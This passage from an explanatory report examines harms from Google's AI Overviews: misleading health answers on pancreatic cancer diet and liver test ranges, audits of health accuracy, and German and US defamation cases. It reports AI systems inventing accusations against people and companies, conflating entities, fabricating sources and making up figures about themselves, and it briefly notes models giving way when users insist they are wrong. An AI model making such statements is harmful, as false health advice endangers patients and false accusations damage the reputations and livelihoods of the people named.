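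To test the effect of AI Overviews directly, researchers could let people search normally, hide the overviews from half of them and then test everyone's knowledge. None of the experiments above did this. Agarwal and Sen already had the extension needed to hide the overviews and would have needed only to add the knowledge test.

### From an error rate to a harm rate

The chance that an answer causes harm is a product of five shares:

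*harm rate = share wrong × share read × share believed × share acted on × share of those acts that cause harm*

The later shares can greatly change the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90,000 of a million AI Overviews are wrong. If half of the readers see the false sentence, a quarter of those believe it and a tenth of those act on it, 1,125 people act on a false claim. About 112 of them are harmed if one such act in ten causes harm, but probably none are if the rate is one in ten thousand.

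Multiplying averages from separate studies would not give a reliable estimate of harm. Researchers would have to measure each share for wrong answers only, because readers may doubt an absurd answer and accept a plausible one. They would also need separate figures for each subject, since a wrong film date and a wrong dose differ most in how often they cause harm. They would then have to subtract the harm that the same people would have suffered from using ordinary links.

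A browser extension could collect much of this. It could save each overview for experts to check, and researchers could later ask readers what they had believed and done. The overviews would be hidden from a comparison group.

Serious harm would still be too rare for an experiment the size of Agarwal and Sen's to detect. Its two main groups made 29,423 searches that triggered an overview or would have triggered one. If one overview in a million led to a serious injury, the experiment would almost certainly record none. Google's logs are large enough to contain such cases, but they do not record what happened to users after they left the page. Researchers can also start with people who were harmed and ask what they had read, as The Washington Post did with the man who called a false cruise-line number.

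## Health answers and the evidence of harm

Wrong answers about health can lead patients to do dangerous things, because patients act on what they read about their illness. The best-known cases come from a January 2026 investigation by the Guardian, a British newspaper. Its reporters ran health searches and showed the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, according to Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. Several reviewers called the answers misleading or wrong.

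### How the cases came to light

British health charities had noticed the two main cases months earlier. In March 2025, 70 organisations, including parts of the National Health Service (NHS), met online to discuss AI Overviews. That May they set out their concerns in *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, published by the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who work in health information.

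The document already described the advice to pancreatic cancer patients and the "normal" ranges for liver blood tests. The British Liver Trust (2026) made it public only in January 2026. If the Guardian's own searches produced the same answers, the faults lasted at least seven months after the charities wrote them down.

The charities and the Guardian also collected other examples. The first one below comes from the Guardian and the rest from the forum's document.

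| Subject | What the AI Overview stated | The charity's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Vaginal cancer | A pap test is a test for it | This is "completely wrong information" |
| Manic episodes | Mania lasts for a week | A week is the minimum, so the answer may put people off seeking help |
| Diets | Eat only one 500-calorie meal on some days | People with eating disorders see this, and under 1,200 calories a day counts as starvation |
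| Multiple sclerosis | The secondary progressive form follows the primary progressive form | They are separate diagnoses with different treatments |
| Baby beds | The Lullaby Trust, a charity for safer infant sleep, worked with the manufacturer Purflo | It never did, and it could find no page that claims so |

The baby bed answer looks invented, although Google argued in 2024 that AI Overviews generally don't make things up. The MS Society corrected the multiple sclerosis answer by publishing a web page that addressed the exact question. It had found the error by chance, and the forum points out that charities can't keep checking Google's answers this way.

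Mind, a mental health charity, objected to Google's AI Overview for "I'm being spied on", a query that someone with psychosis might type. The overview treated the threat as serious and discussed how to identify the spy. That response is reasonable for a person with a violent former partner, but it could reinforce another person's delusion, and Google has only the words of the query to tell the two people apart.

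### High-fat food and pancreatic cancer

An AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods and listed examples. Anna Jewell, a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK, called this "completely incorrect" and warned that patients who followed the advice might not be well enough to have treatment.

The pancreas makes enzymes that digest food. A tumour can block them from reaching the gut, so patients absorb less of what they eat and lose weight. The usual remedy is to take replacement enzymes with food. The enzymes can also help patients cope with chemotherapy, as Pancreatic Cancer UK explains.

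Fatty meals require more of the replacement enzymes, so patients should raise the dose and keep eating fat, a compact source of calories for someone who can manage only small portions. According to Pancreatic Cancer UK's *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?*, patients do not need to avoid any food because of the disease. The charity tells those who have lost weight to choose full-fat milk, yoghurt and butter over low-fat products. Cambridge University Hospitals, an NHS trust, also tells patients to buy full-fat foods and increase their enzymes.

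Following the AI Overview's advice to cut out fat would remove calories from a patient who is already losing weight. The advice sounds sensible because fatty food can cause pain and bloating in a patient who takes too few enzymes, and cutting it out might ease those symptoms. A reader without medical training would have little reason to doubt the answer.

### "Normal" liver blood tests

The second main case began with the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". British family doctors often order these tests, and patients may receive the numbers with no explanation. The AI Overview listed tests in bold, each with a range.

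A liver function test is a group of blood tests, and the normal ranges vary with sex, age and ethnicity. The ranges in the AI Overview were accurate only for adult men, according to the Patient Information Forum. Three of the sources were American and one was Indian, and both countries use different standards from Britain. The forum says the difference from British ranges could be as much as tenfold, but it does not name a test for which this is true.

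Suppose the upper limit for one enzyme is 50 units for men and 35 for women (these numbers are invented). If the published range uses the higher limit, a woman with a result of 42 would fall inside it and might decide that she was well. The range on her own laboratory's report would be a better guide.

Even a correct range can mislead, because some people with serious liver disease have normal results. Several of the tests measure enzymes that leak from damaged cells, and a badly scarred liver may not be leaking much at the time of the test. Conversely, the forum says that 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver.

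Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust objected that the AI Overviews did not warn that people with serious disease can have normal test results. The charity fears that these patients will skip a follow-up appointment. Many people with liver disease have no symptoms until a late stage, so skipping an appointment can deprive them of the chance of an early diagnosis.

The pancreatic cancer answer was false for nearly everyone who would search for it. The problem with the liver answer is harder to detect by checking individual facts, because the answer was true for some readers and misleading for others.

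### Google's replies and the removed answers

Google first told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". It said that, as far as it could assess, the answers linked to "well-known, reputable sources" and recommended seeking expert advice. It also said the "vast majority" of AI Overviews were factual and helpful.

A cropped screenshot can leave out a caution, which is a fair objection, but the list of forbidden foods would have been wrong even with a caution below it. Links to reputable sources don't make an answer correct either, because a model can misstate a good page or apply American figures to a British patient.

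On January 11, the Guardian reported that Google had removed the AI Overviews for the query about liver blood tests and for the same query with "function tests" in place of "blood tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that both queries returned short extracts from ordinary search results when checked two days later.

At first, slightly reworded searches still produced AI Overviews. The Guardian got them for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing these. TechBriefly (2026) reports that TechCrunch tried the variants hours later and got no AI Overviews. The reported removals covered liver tests but not the answers on cancer diets or mental health.

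Google would not comment on individual removals. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, it said its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate" and that high-quality websites supported it. It also said it works on "broad improvements" where AI Overviews miss some context.

Google's clinicians may well be right about the liver ranges, but that wouldn't answer the charity's complaint, because an accurate, well-sourced range can still wrongly reassure some patients. Google did not say which answers its clinicians had accepted, so outsiders can't tell whether "many instances" includes the advice about fat.

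Hebditch welcomed the removals but noted that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading answer. Patients can ask about a blood test in hundreds of ways, so withholding AI Overviews from all searches for normal test ranges would protect more of them than blocking particular phrases. However, it would also remove some useful explanations.

### Where health warnings appear

In February 2026, the Guardian reported that AI Overviews on health showed no warnings when users first saw the medical information. Pat Pataranutaporn, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the newspaper that disclaimers disrupt "automatic trust" and prompt people to read more critically, according to MIT News.

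Someone who reads two lines about liver enzymes and doesn't click "Show more" may never reach the advice to see a doctor. Google can correctly say that its answer recommends expert advice, even though many readers never see it.

Moving the warning to the top would take Google little effort, but a general notice might not help much. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, people preferred wording with instructions on what to do. For liver tests, it would be useful to start by telling patients that a normal result does not rule out disease.

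### The audit of pregnancy and baby-care searches

The Guardian's examples cannot show how common bad health answers are, because the charities and reporters were looking for failures. Hu and colleagues sampled 1,037 questions about pregnancy and baby care from a public collection of 10.4 million real Bing searches, drawing on different question types such as "how to" and "when". They added 471 more by writing positive, negative and neutral versions of 157 yes-or-no questions, such as whether juice is safe for infants. A program ran all 1,508 searches on Google from New York on April 8 and 9, 2025, without logging in.

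AI Overviews appeared on 84% of the pages in the audit. Other research found lower shares for health queries, from 26.6% of trending health searches to 44.1% of medical searches. The higher figure comes from an analysis by the marketing company Ahrefs, cited by Search Engine Journal. Much of the difference probably comes from wording, since every query in the audit was a full question, the form most likely to bring up an AI Overview.

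Human annotators compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet on the 322 pages that had both. The two answers were inconsistent on a third of these pages, but they contradicted each other outright on only 1.8%, or about six pages, for example when one said "safe" and the other said "unsafe". The answers gave different numbers on 18.7% of the pages and differed in some other way on 11.8%, such as in the conditions they attached or how serious they made a risk sound.

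A mismatch in numbers may be trivial, as when two sources give slightly different ages for a baby's first tooth. Outright contradictions were rarer, but some were about questions with serious consequences. On one page, the two features disagreed about eating feta cheese during pregnancy. Feta can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause a miscarriage.

The annotators also looked for safeguards, meaning any suggestion to consult a health professional, and found them in 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of featured snippets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established which questions need such advice. Some, such as how to fold a nappy, don't, so the 89% of AI Overviews without a safeguard can't all be counted as failures. Explicit safeguards were more common, at 13% to 21%, in answers to the yes-or-no questions that the researchers had reworded, many of which asked whether something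 was safe.

Other results were more favourable to Google. Nearly 97% of AI Overviews were highly relevant to the question, and the researchers found no evidence that asking whether something was "safe" or "unsafe" biased the answer. The code of the results pages also contained 157 AI Overviews that Google had generated but hidden from users. These were less relevant than the visible ones and often contained anti-vaccination or anti-abortion material, so Google was filtering out some bad answers.

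The annotators did not judge whether each AI Overview was medically correct. The audit also describes Google's system as it was in April 2025, several models ago.

### Tests against physicians' criteria

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough recent evaluation in *Does the Citation Matter?* Between September 16 and 18, 2026, they submitted 3,611 health questions to Google and received an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built from realistic health conversations.

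Physicians wrote a separate marking scheme for each HealthBench question. An answer might earn seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed dose. The language model GPT-4.1 marked the AI Overviews against these schemes.

| Measure | AI Overviews marked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned for accuracy | 3,016 | 54.2% |
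| Points earned for completeness | 2,922 | 21.6% |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Made a claim that physicians had flagged as inaccurate or potentially harmful | 2,065 | 22.2% |
| Sent the user to care with suitable urgency in an emergency | 413 | 94.9% |

Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the accuracy score does not mean that 46% of the statements were false. The completeness score is low partly because the physicians wrote their scoring schemes for chatbot replies, which tend to be slightly longer than AI Overviews.

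The 22.2% figure is the most worrying. In one of these cases, the physicians had warned against checking blood levels only every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. The general check missed many such errors, since 28% of the AI Overviews that passed it also made a flagged claim.

The 22.2% figure covers only questions for which physicians had anticipated a particular mistake, and people probably make more mistakes on those questions too. These errors appeared in about 13% of all 3,474 AI Overviews that the researchers could mark, but nobody checked the answers to the other questions for comparable claims. The figure also combines statements that are merely inaccurate with ones that could injure someone.

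AI Overviews usually gave the right advice in emergencies, but failed to do so for about 21 of the 413 questions (5.1%). A small failure rate matters more here than elsewhere because a delay of hours can be fatal.

The automatic marking is a weakness, but perhaps not a large one. Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's marks with physicians' marks on 3,000 examples, and GPT-4.1's marks matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' marks matched one another. That also means physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion.

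The questions were much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,714 shorter questions. The researchers did not mark the ordinary search results against the same schemes, so the test cannot show whether patients would do better without AI Overviews.

In a harsher test, published in the journal BMJ Open, researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok about subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. Experts rated 30% of the replies "somewhat problematic" and 19.6% "highly problematic", according to AONL's *Study shows AI chatbots give inaccurate medical information half of the time*. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. The figures should therefore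 not be read as an error rate for typical patients.

### Well-supported claims and dangerous answers

These findings seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' study of trending searches, in which cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims, the highest share for any topic. Much of the conflict disappears because a supported claim can still mislead. The liver ranges could have matched their American and Indian sources exactly, and so counted as supported, but they would still mislead a British woman with a result of 42.

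This kind of check also cannot detect omissions, because a list of claims taken from an answer does not include the warning that the answer should have contained. Missing content was the main reason the physicians marked AI Overviews down.

The two studies still disagree about how well cited pages support the answers. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head. The AI Overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

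Agnoli and colleagues explain the gap by pointing to their harder questions and their different checking model. The checker was strict, but people who read 100 of the statements still found only 67% supported. The checker also judged whole statements, as in Oumi's test, but that alone can't explain the gap, because a statement with three facts would pass about 85% of the time if each fact had a 94.8% chance of support. The questions probably account for much of the gap. Many pages answer a popular health query directly, but there may be no page that addresses a patient's question about two conditions and three medicines.

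Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an AI Overview's citations supported it and its scores for accuracy and completeness. AI Overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with citations. The model may have relied on what it learned in training and found links afterwards, or the cited pages may have been out of date, but the researchers could not tell which.

Patients therefore can't take links as a sign that the advice is good. The 94.8% figure is reassuring about only one fault, and only for popular searches.

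The evidence on source quality is also mixed. In the pregnancy audit, 17% of the AI Overviews' most common sources had low credibility, compared with 35% for the ordinary links. Agnoli and colleagues compared AI Overviews with only the top five ordinary results, and found that AI Overviews relied more on commercial health sites and that their sources scored slightly lower on standard measures of credibility. Both findings can be correct, because the top five results are likely to be better than the rest of the page.

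### Documented injuries

The published accounts of the Guardian's cases report wrong answers and experts' judgements about what could happen to people who follow them, but do not identify a patient injured by an AI Overview. Even the OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), which records the case, summarises the experts as warning that the errors "could worsen health outcomes". The pregnancy audit and the HealthBench test evaluated the text of answers and did not track what happened to patients.

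There appears to be no published case of a patient's injury being traced to an AI Overview. The closest case involves a chatbot. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors did not have his conversation, so they could not confirm ChatGPT's reply, and nothing in the case indicates that it drew on a web search.

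The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety, because hardly anyone can confirm one. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from AI health advice leaves no record outside the company's platform. Users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers cannot measure it. A doctor who suspects a medicine has injured a patient can report it to a regulator, but there is no equivalent procedure for a search answer.

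Health cases rarely leave as much evidence as the case of the man who called the false cruise-line number, who had the phone number, two credit card charges and a search that a reporter could repeat. A pancreatic cancer patient who cuts out fat and becomes too weak for chemotherapy is hard to tell apart from many other patients, because the cancer itself causes weight loss. A clinic may record that a liver patient missed an appointment without learning why. By the time anyone asks, the same query will probably produce a different answer.

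The number of people who follow bad health answers may also be smaller than the charities fear. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior* describes interviews in which people searched for health information while thinking aloud. About a third of them commented on AI Overviews, and most who read them were sceptical. No participant reported stopping at the AI Overview, and one scrolled past it because of the advice to eat rocks. However, people may search more carefully when a researcher is watching, and click data from ordinary searches suggest that few readers open the sources.

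Some of the harm may be indirect. A newly diagnosed patient who gets a short answer from Google may never find a charity's nurse or support group, and this could happen as easily with a correct answer as with a wrong one. Half of the organisations at the 2025 meeting had seen fewer visits to their websites, and about 10% reported fewer calls to their helplines. Most of those with fewer visits blamed AI Overviews, but that is their opinion about the cause, and the charities have an interest in their own traffic.

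Benefits, like harms, go unrecorded. An AI Overview that leads someone with chest pain to go to hospital is no more likely to be recorded than one that leads a liver patient to stay at home. Hospitals could begin to fill both gaps by asking patients what they read before deciding whether to come in, and by saving the AI answer if the patient still has it.

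## False statements about people and companies, and the court rulings on them

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. The victim can usually sue whoever made the statement, and often anyone who repeated it. German courts handle many such cases under the right of personality, which protects a person's good name. Companies have a version of this right.

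Search engines link to billions of pages written by other people, so the law usually protects them from claims over statements on those pages. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) exempts companies from liability for other people's content that they store, if they act once they know it is illegal. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled in 2018 that a search engine has to act only after a specific warning about a violation that is obvious at first glance.

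These rules cover content that comes from someone else. If Google links to a blog that calls a plumber a thief, the plumber can sue the blogger. But if an AI Overview makes the accusation and no web page does, there is no outside author to sue, and the courts have to decide whether the statement is Google's own.

### The scam claims about two Munich publishers

The Munich Regional Court I ruled on May 28, 2026 that such a statement was Google's own. The case, 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026), concerns a publishing house with 12 brands and an online shop, Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

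On January 20, someone searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. A search six days later produced a similar answer. Together, the two overviews contained claims that the business lured customers into subscriptions, billed for services after phone calls that never took place, and changed names to make itself hard to trace. They also included advice on what to do about the supposed scam.

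The accusations concerned other companies, so this was a case of entity conflation. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2 and demanded a binding promise to stop. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which the lawyers then used to resubmit the complaint. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations. On February 24, Google asked for more information. Later searches produced different text, with a warning not to confuse the searched name with that of a dubious company.

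### Why the court held Google directly liable

Under German law, someone can be liable for a violation of another person's rights either as a direct interferer, who causes the violation, or as an indirect interferer, who contributes to a violation by someone else. The victim doesn't have to prove fault in either case. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers.

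Google argued that it was at most an indirect interferer, because the overview only displayed other people's information automatically. The judges disagreed, mainly because the overview contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. It also presented the material in its own words and order, with a summary, a list of the scam's features and recommendations. The judges attributed the statements to Google because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the algorithms.

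The Federal Court of Justice had been lenient with search engines because an operator can't contact the author of every page to check that it is accurate, and because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to an AI Overview. Google can compare the overview with the pages behind it without contacting anyone, and people don't need the overview because they can find their way around the web with links alone.

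A 2013 ruling on autocomplete was closer to the case because it held Google responsible for its own search suggestions, though generally only after a warning. The Munich judges thought an AI Overview went further than autocomplete because it answers a user's question instead of only suggesting one.

The DSA's exemption for stored content did not protect Google, because it covers a company that acts only as a host, and the judges had already found that the overview was Google's own content. They added that the DSA in any case lets national courts order a company to end a violation.

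The judges also considered what would happen to victims if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, because those owners had never accused them of anything. If it took an investigation to show that the statement was false, the publishers could not force Google to act either, so nobody would have to correct it.

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check, but not that this excused Google. German courts already hold newspapers responsible for a complete statement on the front page, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the front page. An AI Overview also makes a complete statement, and the judges found that this one gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that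 if users had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

Research on reading habits supports the judges, since very few readers open the pages that an AI Overview cites. Opening the law firm's article would have helped only partly in this case. It contained a real warning about a real company, so readers would have noticed the mistake only if they realised that the article was about a different business.

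The judgment leaves open whether Google has to check an overview only after a complaint. The judges thought this might be right but did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. They did reject the condition that the violation must be obvious.

Vetrugno concludes that the principle applies beyond search and that companies must answer for whatever their generative systems tell the public. This conclusion is broader than the judgment requires. On a narrower reading, Google has to investigate a complaint about an AI Overview properly, even if the complaint does not prove the error at first glance. It would not necessarily be liable for a false answer that nobody had reported.

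### What the court banned and what it refused

The court examined each accusation separately. German law treats statements of fact differently from opinions because only a statement of fact can be true or false.

| Accusation | How the court treated it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The publishers have links to certain other companies | Fact. A sworn statement denied it and no linked page supported it | Banned |
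| They are known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion, but based on the false link to those companies | Banned |
| They lure customers into subscriptions | Opinion without a factual basis. Reviews showed unhappy customers but no such trap | Banned |
| The publishing house bills people after phone calls that never happened | Fact, taken from the article about another company | Banned |
| They demand payment twice, change names, withhold paid content and ignore enquiries | Damaging facts that Google had to show were true, and did not | Banned |
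| They work with a debt collector | Fact, but not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The publishers did not show it was false | Refused |
| They sell subscriptions and collect debts by dubious means | Neither overview contained this statement | Refused |

The court banned some statements, those about double payment and ignored enquiries, without establishing that they were false. It did so because Google, which had the burden of proof, offered only negative customer reviews, and the judges held that anonymous reviews do not show that a complaint is true. They also rejected Google's defence that it had merely passed the reviews on, because the overview had reworded the complaints.

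German law normally gives opinions strong protection, even if they are harsh or badly reasoned. The judges gave less weight to the opinion in the AI Overview because an algorithm produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. They saw the Overview mainly as part of Google's business.

Google also argued that the case was over because the text had changed. The judges replied that the earlier text might come back, since Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty and could not rule out a repeat. They declined to limit the ban to Germany. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and has to pay 80% of the court costs. The publishers did not ask for damages in these proceedings, so the court did not have to measure any loss.

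### The appeal

The judgment is a preliminary injunction, a fast order for which the parties must make their facts credible but don't have to prove them fully. Google told The Decoder that it was "carefully reviewing" the decision, which was not yet final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). It also said that AI Overviews are designed to reflect information on the web and that people can "dig deeper and verify", a defence the court had rejected. Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that Google would appeal.

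In its present form, the case cannot reach the Federal Court of Justice, because German law allows no appeal to it in injunction proceedings of this kind. That court may address AI liability sooner in a different case. In May 2026, according to Vetrugno, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. A ruling on unfair competition might not settle the rules on personal reputation.

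### A doctor and another man's conviction

A court in Aachen applied the Munich reasoning to AI Mode on September 24, 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor and head of department at a university hospital until June. On August 28, a colleague told him that when someone searched for his name with the German word for a suspension from duties, AI Mode attributed to him a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits. All of these belonged to another former professor. According to Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?*, the criminal case was about sexual coercion.

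The doctor wrote to Google the same day and explained the mistake. Google replied that it would take no action. His lawyer's formal warning on September 15 also failed, and further searches produced similar text. The court banned three versions of the answer less than four weeks after he learned of it.

The evidence that the statements were false is strong. The doctor gave a sworn statement, and the judges knew independently that the criminal case had concerned someone else. However, they issued the order without hearing from Google. Google can still file an objection, which would lead to a hearing.

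The judges held Google responsible because it provides the AI search and knew about the error. They wrote that Google could easily have learned that the statements were false by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. This is a poor test because language models often agree when a user insists that they are wrong, so a man who really had been convicted might get a true statement removed the same way. The Munich court's suggestion of comparing the answer with its sources is better, though here someone would also have had to notice that the sources were about a different professor.

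The law firms Pfitzer and Löffel Abrar advise victims to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time. Both firms are looking for clients, but the advice is sound. LG Berlin II (2026), a decision about searches for imitation perfumes, notes that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode generate new text for every query, so nobody can reliably reproduce an answer.

### Earlier German decisions

Google won the first of these German cases. Plastic surgeons had asked the Frankfurt Regional Court to ban an AI Overview about penis enlargement. On September 10, 2025, the judges refused because they found the answer "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI overview lawsuit*.

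The surgeons had relied on competition law, and nobody had accused them of a crime. The judges accepted that Google dominates the search market and that AI Overviews can reduce visits to other websites. They also accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct a competitor. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* therefore describes the decision as an opening for companies to use antitrust law, even though the surgeons lost.

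The Frankfurt and Munich decisions don't contradict each other on liability, since the Frankfurt judges found no false statement for which Google could be liable. But the Frankfurt judges expected people to read an answer in full, while the Munich judges had in mind someone who reads quickly and goes no further. The Frankfurt standard is generous for a feature that hides part of long answers behind a "Show more" button.

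Two weeks after the Frankfurt decision, the Hamburg Regional Court applied the right of personality to a false statement by the chatbot Grok. Courts in several cities have accepted that an AI company can be responsible for its system's statements, but they have relied on different laws, and the Federal Court of Justice has not yet confirmed any of these rulings.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker, journalist and activist in Tennessee, brought the best-documented US suit against Google, filing it in Delaware in October 2025. So far the suit has only survived a motion to dismiss, which Judge Adams (2026) denied on July 24, 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

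Starbuck's complaint lists 22 false outputs from August to October 2025. According to the complaint, Google's AI generated claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol, and that he had shot a man in the leg. It allegedly invented sources for such claims. Google does not argue that any of the statements are true. The complaint concerns Google's chatbots and related models, including Bard, Gemini and Gemma, so the case is not directly about AI Overviews.

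At this stage, Judge Adams had to assume that Starbuck's allegations were true and decide whether he could possibly win. Delaware's standard is easier for a plaintiff to meet than the federal one. Adams wrote that the opinion expresses no agreement with the allegations. Google assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and it did not rely on Section 230, so the ruling settles neither issue.

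Google objected that Starbuck had not shown who received the statements, and had not shown the necessary fault or any loss.

Starbuck says the statements reached his children, his colleagues and two people who asked him about them. He also cites a response in which Google's AI admitted to giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accuses of constantly lying about him. Adams replied that the number might be right, and that the court could not reject it without evidence.

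The number is probably worthless as evidence. A chatbot does not normally have access to records of what it told other people, and an exact figure is the kind of detail language models make up. The two people who approached Starbuck are better evidence. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other seemed to believe that he had joined the riot. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that both people would eventually have to be named and questioned.

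The objection about fault is the hardest for Starbuck to overcome. Both sides treat him as a public figure, so under American law he has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the speaker is a company, the plaintiff has to show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. At trial, the evidence must be "clear and convincing". A language model has no such state of mind for a court to examine, so the court would have to consider what Google's employees knew.

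Starbuck's best argument is that he warned Google. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee corresponded with him after the first complaint. He also sent two letters that reached Google's legal department on or after July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs. Google objected that he had not disclosed their contents. The judge had not seen the letters, but considered it possible that they identified the same falsehoods and that the right employees read them.

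A weaker argument relies on output from Google's AI that described its own "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google suspects that leading prompts produced this answer. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence. The argument has the same weakness as the user count, because a model's description of its own design is not evidence of how engineers built it.

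Tennessee law does not let courts presume damage, but emotional distress is enough. Starbuck describes fears of an attack on his family and says the FBI is investigating death threats against him. Adams accepted this as a sufficient allegation of damage. Starbuck has not yet had to prove that the AI's statements caused the fears or the threats.

Another American suit, Keene v. Google, survived only in part when a court ruled on it in September 2026.

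### Disclaimers and the OpenAI precedent

Google argues that its accuracy warnings mean no reasonable person would rely on its AI's statements, and that such warnings also count against a finding of malice. It relied on Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. ChatGPT had told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, faced accusations of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe the claim and never published it.

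The Georgia judge found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. Adams notes that the decision came after the parties had gathered evidence, including expert testimony about the disclaimers users saw. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false. Starbuck, by contrast, says he notified Google before the outputs appeared.

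Adams did not decide whether a disclaimer can defeat a claim like Starbuck's. The complaint does not mention one, and the judge did not know how prominent Google's warnings were, what they said or who saw them. Google can raise the defence again once there is evidence on these points.

Such evidence might not help Google much. In Li and Aral's experiment, telling people that AI had written an answer barely lowered their trust in it. Marking the doubtful sentences had more effect. A label such as "we could not confirm that this is the same person" might therefore be a more convincing defence, and it would be more useful to the reader.

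The journalist in the Walters case checked the chatbot's claim and rejected it, and so was not misled. Someone choosing a solar installer has less reason to check an accusation, especially when it appears at the top of an ordinary Google search.

### Lost contracts and a cancelled concert

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over search answers stating that the state's attorney general had taken legal action against it for deceptive sales practices. The company says this never happened and that it lost customers because of the claim. According to a November 2025 New York Times report, it noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024. When it asked former customers why they had left, some said they had seen the claim on Google. The company is seeking at least $110 million in damages.

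Those customers could be important witnesses because they can link a particular answer to a decision to cancel. Their evidence would not automatically justify the full sum, since the company would still have to show how much of its lost business came from Google's answers. Wolf River may also face an easier test of fault than Starbuck. Private plaintiffs in the United States can often win by proving negligence, a lack of reasonable care, though the parties may dispute whether a business counts as a private figure.

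In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community near Halifax, cancelled a concert by the Nova Scotia fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after an AI Overview wrongly described him as a sex offender. The answer had apparently confused him with another man who shared his surname. The community later apologised. MacIsaac's loss is easier to trace to the false answer than Starbuck's because the organisers gave that information as their reason for cancelling. He also said he feared for his safety on stage, a harm that is harder to value in money.

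### The arguments over direct liability

The argument for holding Google directly liable is strongest when the model adds an accusation that no source makes, because only Google wrote the statement and only Google can correct the system that produced it. Google also earns money from the search page on which the statement appears. If Google does not pay for the damage caused by the error, the person named in the answer has to bear it.

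Checking is also more practical than Google suggested in Munich. Xu and colleagues had a language model compare the claims in AI Overviews with the cited pages, and human reviewers nearly always agreed with its labels. Such a check could have flagged the Munich answer, because the law firm's article did not mention the publishers. It would be less reliable when two people share a name, because each part of the answer may match a genuine source.

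One argument against direct liability is that even a very accurate system with billions of users will sometimes defame someone. If Google were liable for every such statement from the moment it appeared, it might stop answering questions about named people and companies. The Munich judges pointed out that users would still have the links. Losing the answers would be a small loss for someone using Google Search, but a larger one for someone using a chatbot whose main purpose is to give answers in prose.

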